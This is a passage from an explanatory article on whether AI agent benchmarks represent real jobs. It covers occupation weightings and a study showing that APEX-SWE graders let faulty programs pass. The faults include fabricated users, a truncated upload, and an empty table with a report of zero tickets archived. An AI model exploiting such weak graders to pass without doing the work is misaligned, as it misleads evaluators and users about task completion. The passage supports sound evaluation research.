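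This concentration exists even though other fields also involve a lot of computer work. By the study's estimate, 88% of management work is digital, as is 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering work, but these fields account for only 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer work that is easy to specify and check, which fits with the popularity of code repositories, where the tests already exist.

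They concede that coding skill may help an agent with other kinds of work, since software is useful almost everywhere. If success at coding reliably predicted success at legal or management work, a benchmark of code repairs could be informative about those jobs despite its low coverage. Showing that it does would require testing agents on both coding and those jobs.

The paper's figures for activities need more caution. It says that benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. To calculate these shares, it weights the number of workers in each occupation by the activity's importance there and adds up the results. If the shares for all 41 activities total 100%, the average is 2.4%, so neither activity is below average. The percentages are low mostly because O*NET lists so many activities. The paper's finding that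 benchmarks largely neglect interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs, is more convincing.

Weighting by pay gives more influence to well-paid work. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses keyword rules to match its tasks to occupations and weights them by total wages as a measure of economic value. Document preparation has the largest share at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8%. These shares describe the balance within the benchmark and don't measure how much of the economy it covers.

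### Work that a task includes but the grader doesn't check

A task can also involve an activity that has no effect on the score. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the activity a task represents separately from what the grader checks. For this, they sorted O*NET's descriptions of duties into 18 activities, such as analysis, record-keeping and troubleshooting. They also criticise benchmarks that are named after an occupation but sample only a small part of it. GDPval, for example, has five public tasks for each occupation.

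They tested the idea on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor. In one task, the agent must write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. The task involves carrying out a procedure and keeping accurate records. Six tests check that the program runs and leaves a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares that file with the original list.

Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty programs for this task. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed. When the researchers added a single check that compared the two lists, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

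They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of the same type. In 13 of them, an agent could change information that should have come from the source and still pass every test. A second reader, working independently, classified 21 of the 25 tasks the same way, and they settled the other four by checking them against their written definitions. They confirmed the fault by running programs for only two tasks. In one of those, a program passed all 14 tests without opening the ticketing system. It uploaded an empty table and reported that it had archived no tickets.

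Eleven of the 13 tasks with the fault had results containing many records, whereas ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. A study based only on the instructions, which is all GPT-5 read for the 43 benchmarks, would count every activity the 25 tasks describe. A stricter measure would count an activity only if an agent that did it wrongly would fail the task.

Hua and colleagues also accept that a benchmark can be useful without representing a whole job. A simpler test can rank agents or forecast their performance if its scores have been shown to predict results in that job. Without that evidence, a claim about an occupation needs tasks that sample its work and graders that check the parts that matter.
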